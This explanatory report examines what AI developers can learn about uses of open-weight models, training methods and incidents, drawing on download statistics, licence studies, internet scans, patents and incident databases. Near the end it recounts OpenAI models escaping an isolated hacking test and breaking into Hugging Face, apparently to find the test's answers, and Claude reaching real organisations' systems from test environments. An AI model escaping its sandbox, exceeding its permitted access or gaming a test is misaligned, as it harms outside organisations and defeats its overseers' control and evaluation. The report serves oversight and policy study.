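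The first two rows describe ordinary practice. Exoscale, a Swiss cloud company, imports a restricted model from Hugging Face with one user's access token and then runs its own stored copy. Engineers often run software in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs. Hugging Face tells users that its newer containers for Dell's servers download the weights when they run. A company whose build system starts a fresh container for every test could therefore add 1,000 downloads in a month before it has any customers.

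A developer can pay Hugging Face for more detail. The company's *Publisher Analytics* describes daily totals for customers on its business plans, but these totals still count the same user many times. An add-on to the most expensive plan provides a log of every request, with its time, country, region and software, and a scrambled code for the user's account or IP address. The developer could then see that 1,000 downloads came from one address, but a single request wouldn't show whether the address belonged to a hobbyist or to a host with a million users.

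For datasets, Hugging Face removes some repeats from its figures by treating everything one IP address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. For models, even the all-time totals can change unexpectedly. Several publishers saw theirs fall in 2026, and someone replying in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* could not establish whether this was a bug or a correction.

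People also use downloads to compare countries. Chinese models now account for 17.1% of global downloads and American models for 15.8%, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face cited by the think tank CEPA. Two years earlier, the American share was more than 60%. A drop that large probably reflects a real change in which models engineers choose. The current gap of 1.3 percentage points is much weaker evidence of what they choose, because it could come from a few build systems that download the same model repeatedly, or from a model family with more sizes to try.

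### Names behind the downloads

A developer can collect some names by gating a model, which means requiring people to request access. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, applicants must share their username and email address, and the developer can add other questions, such as who employs them or why they want the model. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to whole organisations. Meta's help page *Hugging Face*, for people who want its Llama models, describes a form, a licence to accept and a review that can take a few days.

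Meta rejects some requests for access to its gated models. In August 2026, a user named hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, one of its image models, in a post titled *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. The applicant listed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China and described academic research on robots. The post doesn't include a reason for the refusal.

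For the triage firm, the form would record one engineer's name and email address, and perhaps the words "medical software", but not the 400 hospitals. If the engineer then uploaded a compressed copy of the model to a page without a gate, people could download that copy without filling in the form.

### What licences add

Custom licences can make some users identify themselves. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes open-weight licences that limit commercial use or volume, ban certain uses, or require users to credit the developer. Meta's terms for Llama require any service with more than 700 million users to ask for a separate licence, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a reprint of a Reuters report. The triage firm is far too small for that rule to apply, but a requirement to credit the developer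 would cover it, and the developer could then find the firm's product with an ordinary web search.

Most popular open-weight models come without an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, and 85.0% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. That figure excludes Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so someone who downloads Qwen may never learn that it exists. Including it would raise the figure to about 40%.

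Even a policy that users have seen may not bind them. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that are only linked to and that users don't have to accept. About 61% of the 500 models also use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant such broad rights that they leave little room for a separate list of banned uses. And a developer can't enforce its policy against violations it can't see.

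Permissive licences require people who redistribute a model to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. If everyone complied, a developer could find public software that uses its model by searching for its notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Of the models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, so their users had no full text to pass on. Among applications built on models that had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

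The team's method for finding those applications is more useful to a developer than the notices are. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's full name, then analysed the Python files that contained it to check that the code loaded the model. After they excluded projects that no GitHub user had starred, 66,819 applications remained. Any developer could run the same search for its own models and read what each project is for. The search would miss the triage tool, whose code is private, and it can't show whether anyone uses a published project.

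### Published derivatives and their lost restrictions

Derivatives on Hugging Face are probably the best public evidence of what people intend to use a model for. When people upload a model fine-tuned to summarise X-ray reports, they usually say so on the model card. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, found 1,033,781 links between parent and child models among the 2.14 million public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They took the links from the parent-model field, the text of the cards, and model names that indicate a compressed copy. Comparing weights can identify some parents that publishers didn't list.

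Xu and colleagues measured how often a developer's restrictions remain visible as others build on its model. They started with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed their descendants for up to ten steps. Each step is one act of fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar modification. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, which is a fall of about four-fifths every three steps.

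Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record contained enough evidence to tell whether a restriction applied. The evidence was sufficient for 38% of models one step away from the original. That share rose to around half for the next few steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call the seventh step the governance horizon because, from there on, the evidence is missing or ambiguous for more than 80% of models.

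A restriction may still be legally binding after it has disappeared from a model's card. If a hospital downloads a compressed copy of a merged model partly derived from Llama, it could break Meta's terms without having had any way to read them. Meta couldn't find the hospital's model by searching for its own licence. The study covers one website at one moment, and its program for recognising restrictions missed about 9% of them in a test, so the exact half-life is less certain than the steep decline.

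Licence terms survive better in ordinary software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, starting from packages with a strict open-source licence. On a scale from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict), average strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. A Python package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form. When a model is fine-tuned, its abilities carry over automatically, but its licence terms survive only if each new publisher repeats them.

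### Hosted copies

Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them. DeepSeek and Z.AI, for example, run APIs and can collect the same records from their API customers as developers of closed models can from theirs. But these customers are not representative of all users, because people often run a model themselves when their data is confidential, they have altered the model, or a hosted service would ban them. A developer could see very few medical questions on its own API while hundreds of hospitals asked such questions on their own machines.

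Other hosts know how many tokens they process and may share the total with the developer or publish it. OpenRouter, for example, publishes rankings of models by the tokens it forwards. These figures measure actual use, unlike download counts. But they cover only that company's customers, and a large customer may leave a routing service for a direct contract as its use of the model grows. Its traffic would then disappear from the rankings.

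### Reports from the software that runs the model

Weights are only numbers and can't send messages, but the software that runs them can. vLLM, a widely used program that serves a model to many users at once, sends anonymous statistics to its maintainers by default, according to its *Usage Stats Collection* page. The page's example, from an early version of vLLM, describes a machine in Google's cloud with two Nvidia L4 processors. It includes the machine's memory, the program's settings and the model's architecture, but no prompts or answers.

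Thousands of derivatives may share the same architecture, so the record wouldn't distinguish the triage model from its parent. The maintainers publish part of the data in aggregate, and a developer could learn from it which architectures are popular and what hardware people run them on. Anyone can turn the reports off with one setting, and a server without an internet connection can't send them.

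Two Hugging Face programs send similar signals. The company's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a serving program that reports when it starts, every 15 minutes while it runs, and when it stops, but only if it runs inside a Docker container. A developer with access to these reports would know how long a server had been running but not how many questions it had answered. *Usage Stats Collection* describes a training library that sends one anonymous message each time someone sets up a training run. These messages could show that fine-tuning is becoming more common, but not what anyone trains a model to do.

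### Scanning the internet for open servers

Researchers can find some private copies without anyone's cooperation. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and many owners who do this don't set a password. A scanner can contact these servers and retrieve a list of their models and what they can do.

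SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published with the internet-scanning company Censys in January 2026, reports that 293 days of these scans found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. China had the largest share, a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026). Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

The scans also gave some hints about what the servers were used for. About 48% of them offered tool calling, so their models could be connected to other software. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety limits. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that a server revealed.

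The total of 175,108 exaggerates how many servers were running at any one time. The scans detected 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for three-quarters of all detections. The total may also count some computers more than once, because the addresses of home internet connections often change. Other counts differ widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 servers identified with high confidence, more than a quarter of them on non-standard ports, which a simpler scan wouldn't check. In May 2026 the security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, according to NewMaxx (2026).

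Such a scan gives Meta good evidence that people all over the world run Llama on their own machines, but it doesn't reliably show who they are. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, and even a known network may belong to an internet provider with millions of customers. The sample also includes only servers that were left open, so it would miss a hospital that had secured its own.

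### Llama and the Chinese military

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. Six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B for conversation and question answering in the military field, aiming to gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

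Meta's terms at the time banned military use. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that the Chinese military was not authorised to use its models. A Meta spokesperson called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Dawn notes that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. Meta could not close an account or disable a copy in Beijing.

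Reuters learned of the link to Llama from the researchers' own paper, which named the model. We can therefore infer little from the discovery about how many military projects use Llama without publishing anything. The effects also remained unknown, because Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do and the paper didn't specify whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the team had achieved much, because they had trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogue records.

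The same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use its models for such work, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Allowing this use doesn't make it easier for Meta to observe. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on isolated classified networks without a relationship with OpenAI. By contrast, when an agency runs Claude through Palantir, Anthropic at least knows about the arrangement.

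### What developers say they monitor

In a framework published for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026, Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are public, developers can't monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source. This admission is more convincing because Z.AI releases open-weight models itself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Tse and colleagues propose three indirect signals instead, but acknowledge that these "do not close the visibility gap".

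A developer can study abuse on comparable hosted models and assume that people try the same things with downloaded copies. If OpenAI reports that scammers use ChatGPT to write romantic messages, Z.AI can reasonably expect someone to use its GLM models that way too, but it can't estimate how many people do. Criminals whom OpenAI bans have a particular reason to switch to a model that nobody monitors, so a larger share of users may be abusive than on ChatGPT.

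The developer can also search public sites for modified versions of its model, such as those advertised as answering any request, and download them for testing. People who remove a model's safeguards for their own use don't need to upload the result, so the developer can miss those versions. But an uploaded version may supply many people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

The last proposal is for companies to share early warnings. For example, if the group whose accounts asked ChatGPT how to automate phishing with DeepSeek ran the weights themselves, DeepSeek would have had no record of their work. OpenAI could have privately warned DeepSeek what to test for in its next model, though this couldn't have stopped the group from using the current one.

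Meta writes that it applies the same standards to open, API and closed deployments, but the information it can collect differs between them. In the governance chapter of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company promises that its reports will cover risks it observed in any deployment before publication, including limited tests with its own users. It also promises to update a report after a major incident or when a closed model becomes open. Meta relies on internal and external sources for information about incidents. For an open model, most of these sources would have to be external. Meta adds that the wider community can inspect open models independently.

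Regulators have mostly accepted that developers can't do much more. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models.

### Watching before the weights are public

A developer loses most of its view of how a model is used once it publishes the weights, so it can try to learn as much as possible beforehand. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines (the American company behind the open-weight Inkling models), proposes widening access in stages. A small group would use the model through an API first, then the public would use it under monitoring, and the weights would follow only if the evidence supported it. A developer could also let customers fine-tune the model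 on its servers, which would show what they want to adapt it for. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API came next, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

During a monitored period, a developer can find ordinary problems as well as misuse. If many people asked a new model about chest pain, its developer could test whether the answers were worse for women and, if so, retrain the model before the triage firm downloaded it. After release, a correction helps only those who choose to install it.

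The period before the weights are released is less informative about determined attackers, because someone who knows that the weights will be public in three months can wait. The developer also sees how people behave with the safeguards on, and must guess what they would do without them. Meta may soon be able to test such guesses. It announced in August that it would release the weights of a version of its more advanced Muse Spark model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). If Meta compares its own records of Muse Spark with the derivatives that people later publish, it could find out which uses it had failed to predict.

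Staged release disadvantages the people who most need to run a model locally. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company gets nothing from a hosted trial, and neither does a clinic without reliable internet. They have to wait for the weights, and the trial will give the developer few examples of how they would use the model.

### What hosting platforms could add

Sites such as Hugging Face can track every download from their own pages, and Tse and colleagues consider these sites and the companies that deploy models the main places left for identity checks and monitoring. A site could require an account for each download or make every publisher declare a licence. Xu and colleagues simulated the licence requirement, along with a rule that gave each derived model the licence terms of the model it was built from. The second rule barely helped until the site enforced it almost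 everywhere, because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence. Requiring publishers to declare a licence for 75% of unlabelled models moved the governance horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, though individual runs ranged from eight to more than 30.

Better labels would help a developer follow its model from one publisher to the next, but they would show nothing about a copy on a hospital's server. An identity check at download would still record only the engineer who downloaded the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access would push the security problem into less visible places. That seems right for a ban on popular models, because people would keep copying them privately. The argument is less persuasive against a simple sign-in, which most engineers would probably tolerate if the model were good enough.

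A developer could see far more if the software used to run its model sent back users' prompts. But many people choose open weights so that nobody else can read their data, and they could remove the reporting code or switch to another program. The developer would then receive prompts only from the users with the least to hide.

Developers might do better to give users a reason to identify themselves. For example, a developer could email warnings about serious faults to anyone who registered, and so learn which organisations relied on its model. The triage firm could register on behalf of all 400 hospitals without sending the developer any patient records.

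## What can the publisher of a training method know?

Suppose the triage firm improves its downloaded model with a training method it found in a paper. The method's publisher will learn even less about this than the model's developer does. The firm can write its own code from the paper's formulas, so it needs to download at most the paper, and many people read a paper without ever using its method. The firm also doesn't have to accept a licence, because copyright protects the paper's text and any code that comes with it, but not the method. The publisher could patent the method, but to enforce the patent it would first have to find out who was using it.

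An outsider may not be able to tell from the finished model how the firm trained it. To test whether a model is a modified copy, an investigator compares it with the suspected original, but a training method has no weights to compare. If two firms trained the same base model on the same cases with different algorithms, each would end up with slightly changed weights and a model that ranks patients better. An outsider usually couldn't tell from the weights which algorithm either had used.

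### The evidence that remains

The publisher has to rely on what adopters choose to write down.

| Evidence | Rough delay | Uses it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Weeks for preprints, often a year or more for journals | Unpublished work, and papers that credit another source |
| Patents | Three to four years | Secret uses, and uses nobody tries to patent |
| Public code | Days to months | Anything in private code |
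| Technical reports | Until the adopter releases a model and describes it | Models without a report, and steps the report leaves out |
| Job and product descriptions | Unpredictable, and a job advert may come before the use | Most uses, because companies rarely name their algorithms |

Citations are easy to count, but a paper may cite a method only to criticise it. Citation counts also miss some groups of users. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the research literature excludes classified work and unpublished industry research.

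Public code often appears sooner. Hugging Face's *open-r1*, for example, is a public project to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. GitHub can also list the public projects that depend on a piece of software. But training libraries usually include several algorithms, so a project may depend on a library without using the publisher's method.

A job advert that lists experience with a method suggests that the company is interested in it, though the recruiter may simply have named every well-known algorithm. Product descriptions are even less helpful. A hospital choosing a triage tool wants to know how often it is right, so the tool's maker has little reason to mention how it trained the model.

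### GRPO, from school mathematics to CT scans

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a good example of a method that spread widely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a way to improve a small model's mathematics. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by doing without the second model and comparing several answers to the same prompt instead:

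Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

If the triage firm used GRPO, its model might generate eight answers about one old case, and a program would score each answer 1 if it gave the right level of urgency and 0 if it didn't. If two were right, the mean score would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The advantage would be about 1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

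GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The method became famous 11 months later, when DeepSeek used it to train R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces the steps from DeepSeekMath to R1. DeepSeek first applied GRPO to the base version of its V3 model, with automatic rewards for accurate answers in the right format, and then added a small amount of human-designed data. Outsiders can trace these steps because DeepSeek described them in unusual detail, including two approaches that failed.

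According to Wolfe's *GRPO++*, developers later used GRPO to train most open-source reasoning models. By 2026 researchers were also using it in fields far from mathematics. *GRRM* (2026) applies it to translation, *READ More than What You See* (2026) to audio description, and *NTDH* (2026) to the analysis of emotions. In September, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) used it to train a model that writes reports on CT scans. DeepSeek could find all of these papers by searching for the method's name, but it couldn't learn from them whether any hospital uses the CT model.

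A citation search can miss even published uses of a method. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of how models correct their own mistakes in Korean, uses GRPO but cites the R1 paper for it, so a count of *DeepSeekMath* citations would miss this study.

Adopters also change the method. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) removed a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point and changed how the training averages over tokens. The resulting method was close to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, with each reward adjusted relative to its group. The paper still calls its method GRPO, but another team might have called it a version of REINFORCE.

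In July 2025, *GSPO*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, reported that GRPO became so unstable in long training runs that a model could collapse irreversibly. It proposed a variant under a new name, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). A company that adopts GSPO may cite only Qwen, although the method still compares answers within a group, as DeepSeek's GRPO does.

Distillation can unintentionally hide the use of a method. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models for different subjects, then distilled their abilities into the final model. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in its previous recipe. DeepSeek explained these steps, but if another company did the same and described only the last stage, its report wouldn't mention GRPO. Similarly, a company that trains a model on R1's answers benefits from GRPO without running it.

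Public sources mostly don't show which methods were used to train the largest closed models, because their developers disclose little about training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. He marks 24 of the models as open-weight, and none of the reports comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Engineers at these companies can read *DeepSeekMath* too, so the lack of reports isn't evidence that they don't use GRPO. Lambert also warns that a team may have used a technique without mentioning it in its report.

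Informal knowledge fills some of these gaps. According to Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, people in the field largely knew when ChatGPT came out that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO. A publisher with the right contacts might learn something similar about its own method, but would struggle to check this or work out how many other companies used the method.

### Following computer vision into patents

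*The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, a preprint by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), traced research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, into patents. It linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published the study in 2025, but the details here come from the preprint.

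The study took its citation links from an existing database. A manual check found that over 99% of the links in the database were correct, but that the database contained only 78% of the real ones, so the study missed about one citation in five.

Six researchers read the text and figures of a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them. They developed categories as they read, discussed disagreements until they agreed, and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each document targeted.

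| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. This was sometimes hard to notice. One paper was described as a study of object classification and never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny print in a figure listed "person sitting" among the objects. A publisher who searched only the text of later papers would miss uses like this.

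For the full collection, the team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of more than 50 words and phrases, including "surveillance", "prison", "pedestrian", "face" and "office". Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share linked to surveillance by this measure rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by patents also more than tripled, so the number linked to surveillance grew more than fivefold. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, gives the same fivefold increase for the *Nature* version.

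The word list makes these shares less certain than the hand-coded figures. It includes "hand", "man" and "purchase", which can appear in a patent that has nothing to do with watching people. The team checked each word in ten randomly chosen patents and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", but a word that is misleading in 10% of patents has about a 35% chance of being misleading in none of the ten. A paper that many patents cite also has more chances to match. But the study missed some citations and could search only the abstracts of some patents, so Kalluri and colleagues think the true extent of surveillance may be greater.

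Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance broadly, to include any gathering of data that can be connected to people. A patent for a driverless car that brakes for pedestrians would count. They argue that the mere possibility of monitoring can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. Even so, the 79% figure doesn't measure the share of papers that helped to build police cameras.

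A patent is evidence that someone intended a use, but it doesn't show that anyone deployed the invention. An inventor can get a patent without selling a product, and patent lawyers often list many possible uses so that the patent covers as much as possible. One patent in the hand-coded sample mentions automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. This shows that someone wanted to cover that use, but not that any camera at either border runs the software. A patent's citation of a paper also doesn't prove that the invention relies on that paper.

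A new paper also typically takes three to four years to lead to a published patent, so the team left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of its comparison over time. If GRPO follows the same pattern, most of the first patents that build on it will appear in 2027 or 2028. Many companies may have replaced it by then.

### Can foresight replace observation?

A publisher that can't see individual uses may still be able to predict the kinds of use. Kalluri and colleagues' results support this for much of computer vision. They studied uses that researchers and inventors had described themselves, so these uses were not hard to foresee. Someone who publishes a better way to recognise faces can expect police forces and phone makers to want it. The publisher could then add warnings, test how often the method misidentifies people with darker skin, or decide not to release the code.

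Prediction gives less guidance when a method has many uses. Kalluri and colleagues found links to surveillance even in subfields such as computer graphics, which has no obvious connection to tracking people. CSET points out that companies often use algorithms such as facial recognition to tag people in social media photos, but progress in the same field could help governments repress people. A computer-graphics researcher could correctly predict that some surveillance patents will build on her work and still not know which of her projects to drop.

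GRPO is even more general. In 2024 its inventors could have predicted that people would try it on any task where a program can score the answers. That includes CT reports and translation, but also phishing emails scored by how many people click on the link. The prediction would have been correct but would hardly have helped DeepSeek decide whether to publish. Keeping GRPO secret would not have stopped a determined fraudster, who could have used PPO, which needs more computing power.

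DeepSeek could more usefully have asked whom the method would help most. GRPO removes PPO's second model, which is about as large as the one being trained, so it matters most to teams with few graphics processors. A publisher can therefore expect small companies and university groups to adopt a method like GRPO, even if it can't list them. For a harmful use, the publisher could ask whether cost had been the obstacle.

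The publisher can also warn about faults that don't depend on who adopts the method. GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group, so, as *GRRM* explains, a reward that ranks a worse answer above a better one pushes the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the triage firm rewarded its model for matching nurses' past decisions, and those nurses had rated women's chest pain too low. GRPO would then train the model to repeat their mistake. The publisher could describe this danger in the paper without knowing the firm exists, but it would never find out whether the firm had read the warning.

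## What do incident reports add?

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself. His father searched his phone and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, many of them about suicide. According to the lawsuit his parents filed in August, OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI had the conversations and the flags, but someone else had to tell the company that he had died.

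An incident report is an account of harm, or of a near miss, that somebody connects to an AI system. A developer can learn from it what happened to a person after a conversation ended, or learn about uses it has no records of, such as those of a downloaded model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares incident reporting for AI with the systems that collect reports of medical complications and faulty equipment. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to send one and who receives it, since a developer may learn nothing if every report goes to a government office.

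### From a patient to the developer

Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a tight chest. The triage tool suggests she can wait, the nurse agrees, and she has a heart attack in the waiting room. She survives with lasting heart damage.

The patient may not know that software played any part. If she complains, it will probably be about the wait. The hospital's safety officer has to find out that the tool suggested the low rating, which is hard if the nurse saw the suggestion on a screen but it wasn't saved in the patient's record. He also has to suspect that the tool was at fault. Nurses sometimes make the same mistake without software, so he might blame the nurse and close the case.

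If the hospital does write to the tool maker, the firm has to work out whether the error came from the model, the firm's standing instructions or an old record that the firm added to the prompt. If changing the instructions stops the error, the firm may make the change and tell nobody, partly because it is trying to sell the tool to other hospitals.

A report that reaches the developer may have lost the details that would make it useful. The firm might remove the patient's age and medical history to protect her privacy, even though those details made the model's answer wrong. The developer needs the time, and preferably the request's identifier, to find the exchange in its logs, and it may already have deleted the text after 30 days. If the developer receives only a complaint that the model underrates chest pain in women, its support staff may file that with thousands of others.

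The report can get lost at any of five steps: the patient complains, the hospital connects her injury to the tool, the hospital tells the tool maker, the tool maker tells the developer, and the developer's support staff pass the report to someone who can fix the model. If half of the remaining cases got through each step, 1,000 injuries would lead to about 31 useful reports.

Some laws require reporting along part of this route. If US regulators treat the triage tool as a medical device, a hospital that learns the device may have contributed to a death must tell both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it normally has to tell the manufacturer. But the manufacturer is the triage firm, so the report may still not reach the model's developer.

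### Complaints and flaw reports

| Channel | What it can add | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users' complaints | The conversation and the user's objection to it | Wrong answers that the user believed |
| Researchers' flaw reports | A fault that others can reproduce | Whether the fault has hurt anyone |
| Public databases | Harm involving any company's model | Events that made no news, and often the model's name |
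| Sharing between companies | Activity on other companies' services | Whatever a company would rather keep quiet |
| Lawsuits | Medical records, sworn testimony, internal documents | Harm that nobody sues over |

A complaint made inside the developer's own app is the easiest to use because it can include the conversation. But people complain about problems they notice, such as a refusal or a rude answer. A patient who believes a wrong answer about her medicine has no reason to complain unless it makes her ill, and even then she may not connect her illness to the answer.

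A researcher can find a fault before anyone gets hurt. For example, she could write 1,000 pairs of cases, each pair identical except for the patient's sex, and give them to the triage tool. If the tool rated the woman as less urgent in 60 pairs and the man as less urgent in 12, the developer would have a failure rate and a test it could repeat after changing the model. The heart attack in the waiting room provides neither. But her invented cases can't show how often real nurses would follow the bad advice.

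Bommasani and colleagues see advantages in outside researchers, who are far more numerous than a developer could employ, come from more varied backgrounds, and don't depend on the developer for their income. But companies' terms of service often forbid independent testing, so a researcher who reports a fault may lose her account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for legal protection for such testing.

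It can also be hard to know where to send a report. A prompt that gets around one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, and a fault in a model may affect every application built on it. Bommasani and colleagues want a system that would pass each flaw report to everyone who may need to act on it, and suggest using it for incidents too. The triage firm could then hear directly about a fault in the model it uses, even if the developer didn't know the firm was a customer.

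### Public databases and the news

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and a small non-profit maintain. Its editors look for an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. They require a published account, usually a news story, and add later stories about the same event to the same entry. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025.

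The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles worldwide, picks out those about AI and groups the ones that seem to describe the same event. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The two databases can therefore give quite different totals for the same month.

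Both databases depend on what journalists choose to cover. A chatbot's part in a teenager's death makes international news, while a triage tool that delays treatment for one woman in 5,000 might never appear in a newspaper. Journalists are also more likely to mention ChatGPT than an obscure application. Many stories about a fake video don't identify the model that made it, so a developer that searches the databases for its own name will miss them.

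The databases also lack a denominator, the total number of uses, harmful or not. The table illustrates why one is needed, using invented figures for the triage tool. Between the two years shown, the firm improves the tool and a newspaper publishes a story about the tool's mistakes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the tool rates | 1 million | 2 million |
| Patients its errors harm | 100 | 80 |
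| Share of those cases that somebody reports | 10% | 50% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports have quadrupled, but the number of patients harmed has fallen by a fifth, and the risk to each patient has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. The firm's logs could supply the number of patients. To learn how many injuries go unreported, somebody would have to check a random sample of patients' records. In the first year, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 records to find one injury.

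A rise in reported incidents doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become riskier to use, because use may have grown faster. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, so incidents per user may have fallen. But many of the incidents involved fake videos, driverless cars or facial recognition, and ChatGPT's growth doesn't show how much the use of those technologies grew.

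### What companies learn from each other

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems using more than 17,000 automated actions. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. They had escaped from an isolated test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. They apparently attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

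This was an internal test, not a customer's use, but it shows how much a developer can miss even on its own machines. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

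OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's policy on cyber threats, told California legislators that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). It found three cases in which somebody had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Claude had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic already had these logs but apparently hadn't found the break-ins until it searched them after OpenAI's accident. Because Anthropic also reported how many logs it reviewed, readers can calculate a rate of about one in 47,000, which makes its count more informative than most incident counts.

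Developers also send information to victims. Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic shut down the operation, notified the victims and published an account for other defenders. A victim can then check whether files were stolen from its systems and may be able to tell Anthropic how much damage the group did.

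In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement should help with attackers who move from one model to another. It will probably help less with ordinary errors, such as a bad triage rating, because a company has little reason to tell its competitors that its product gives poor medical advice.

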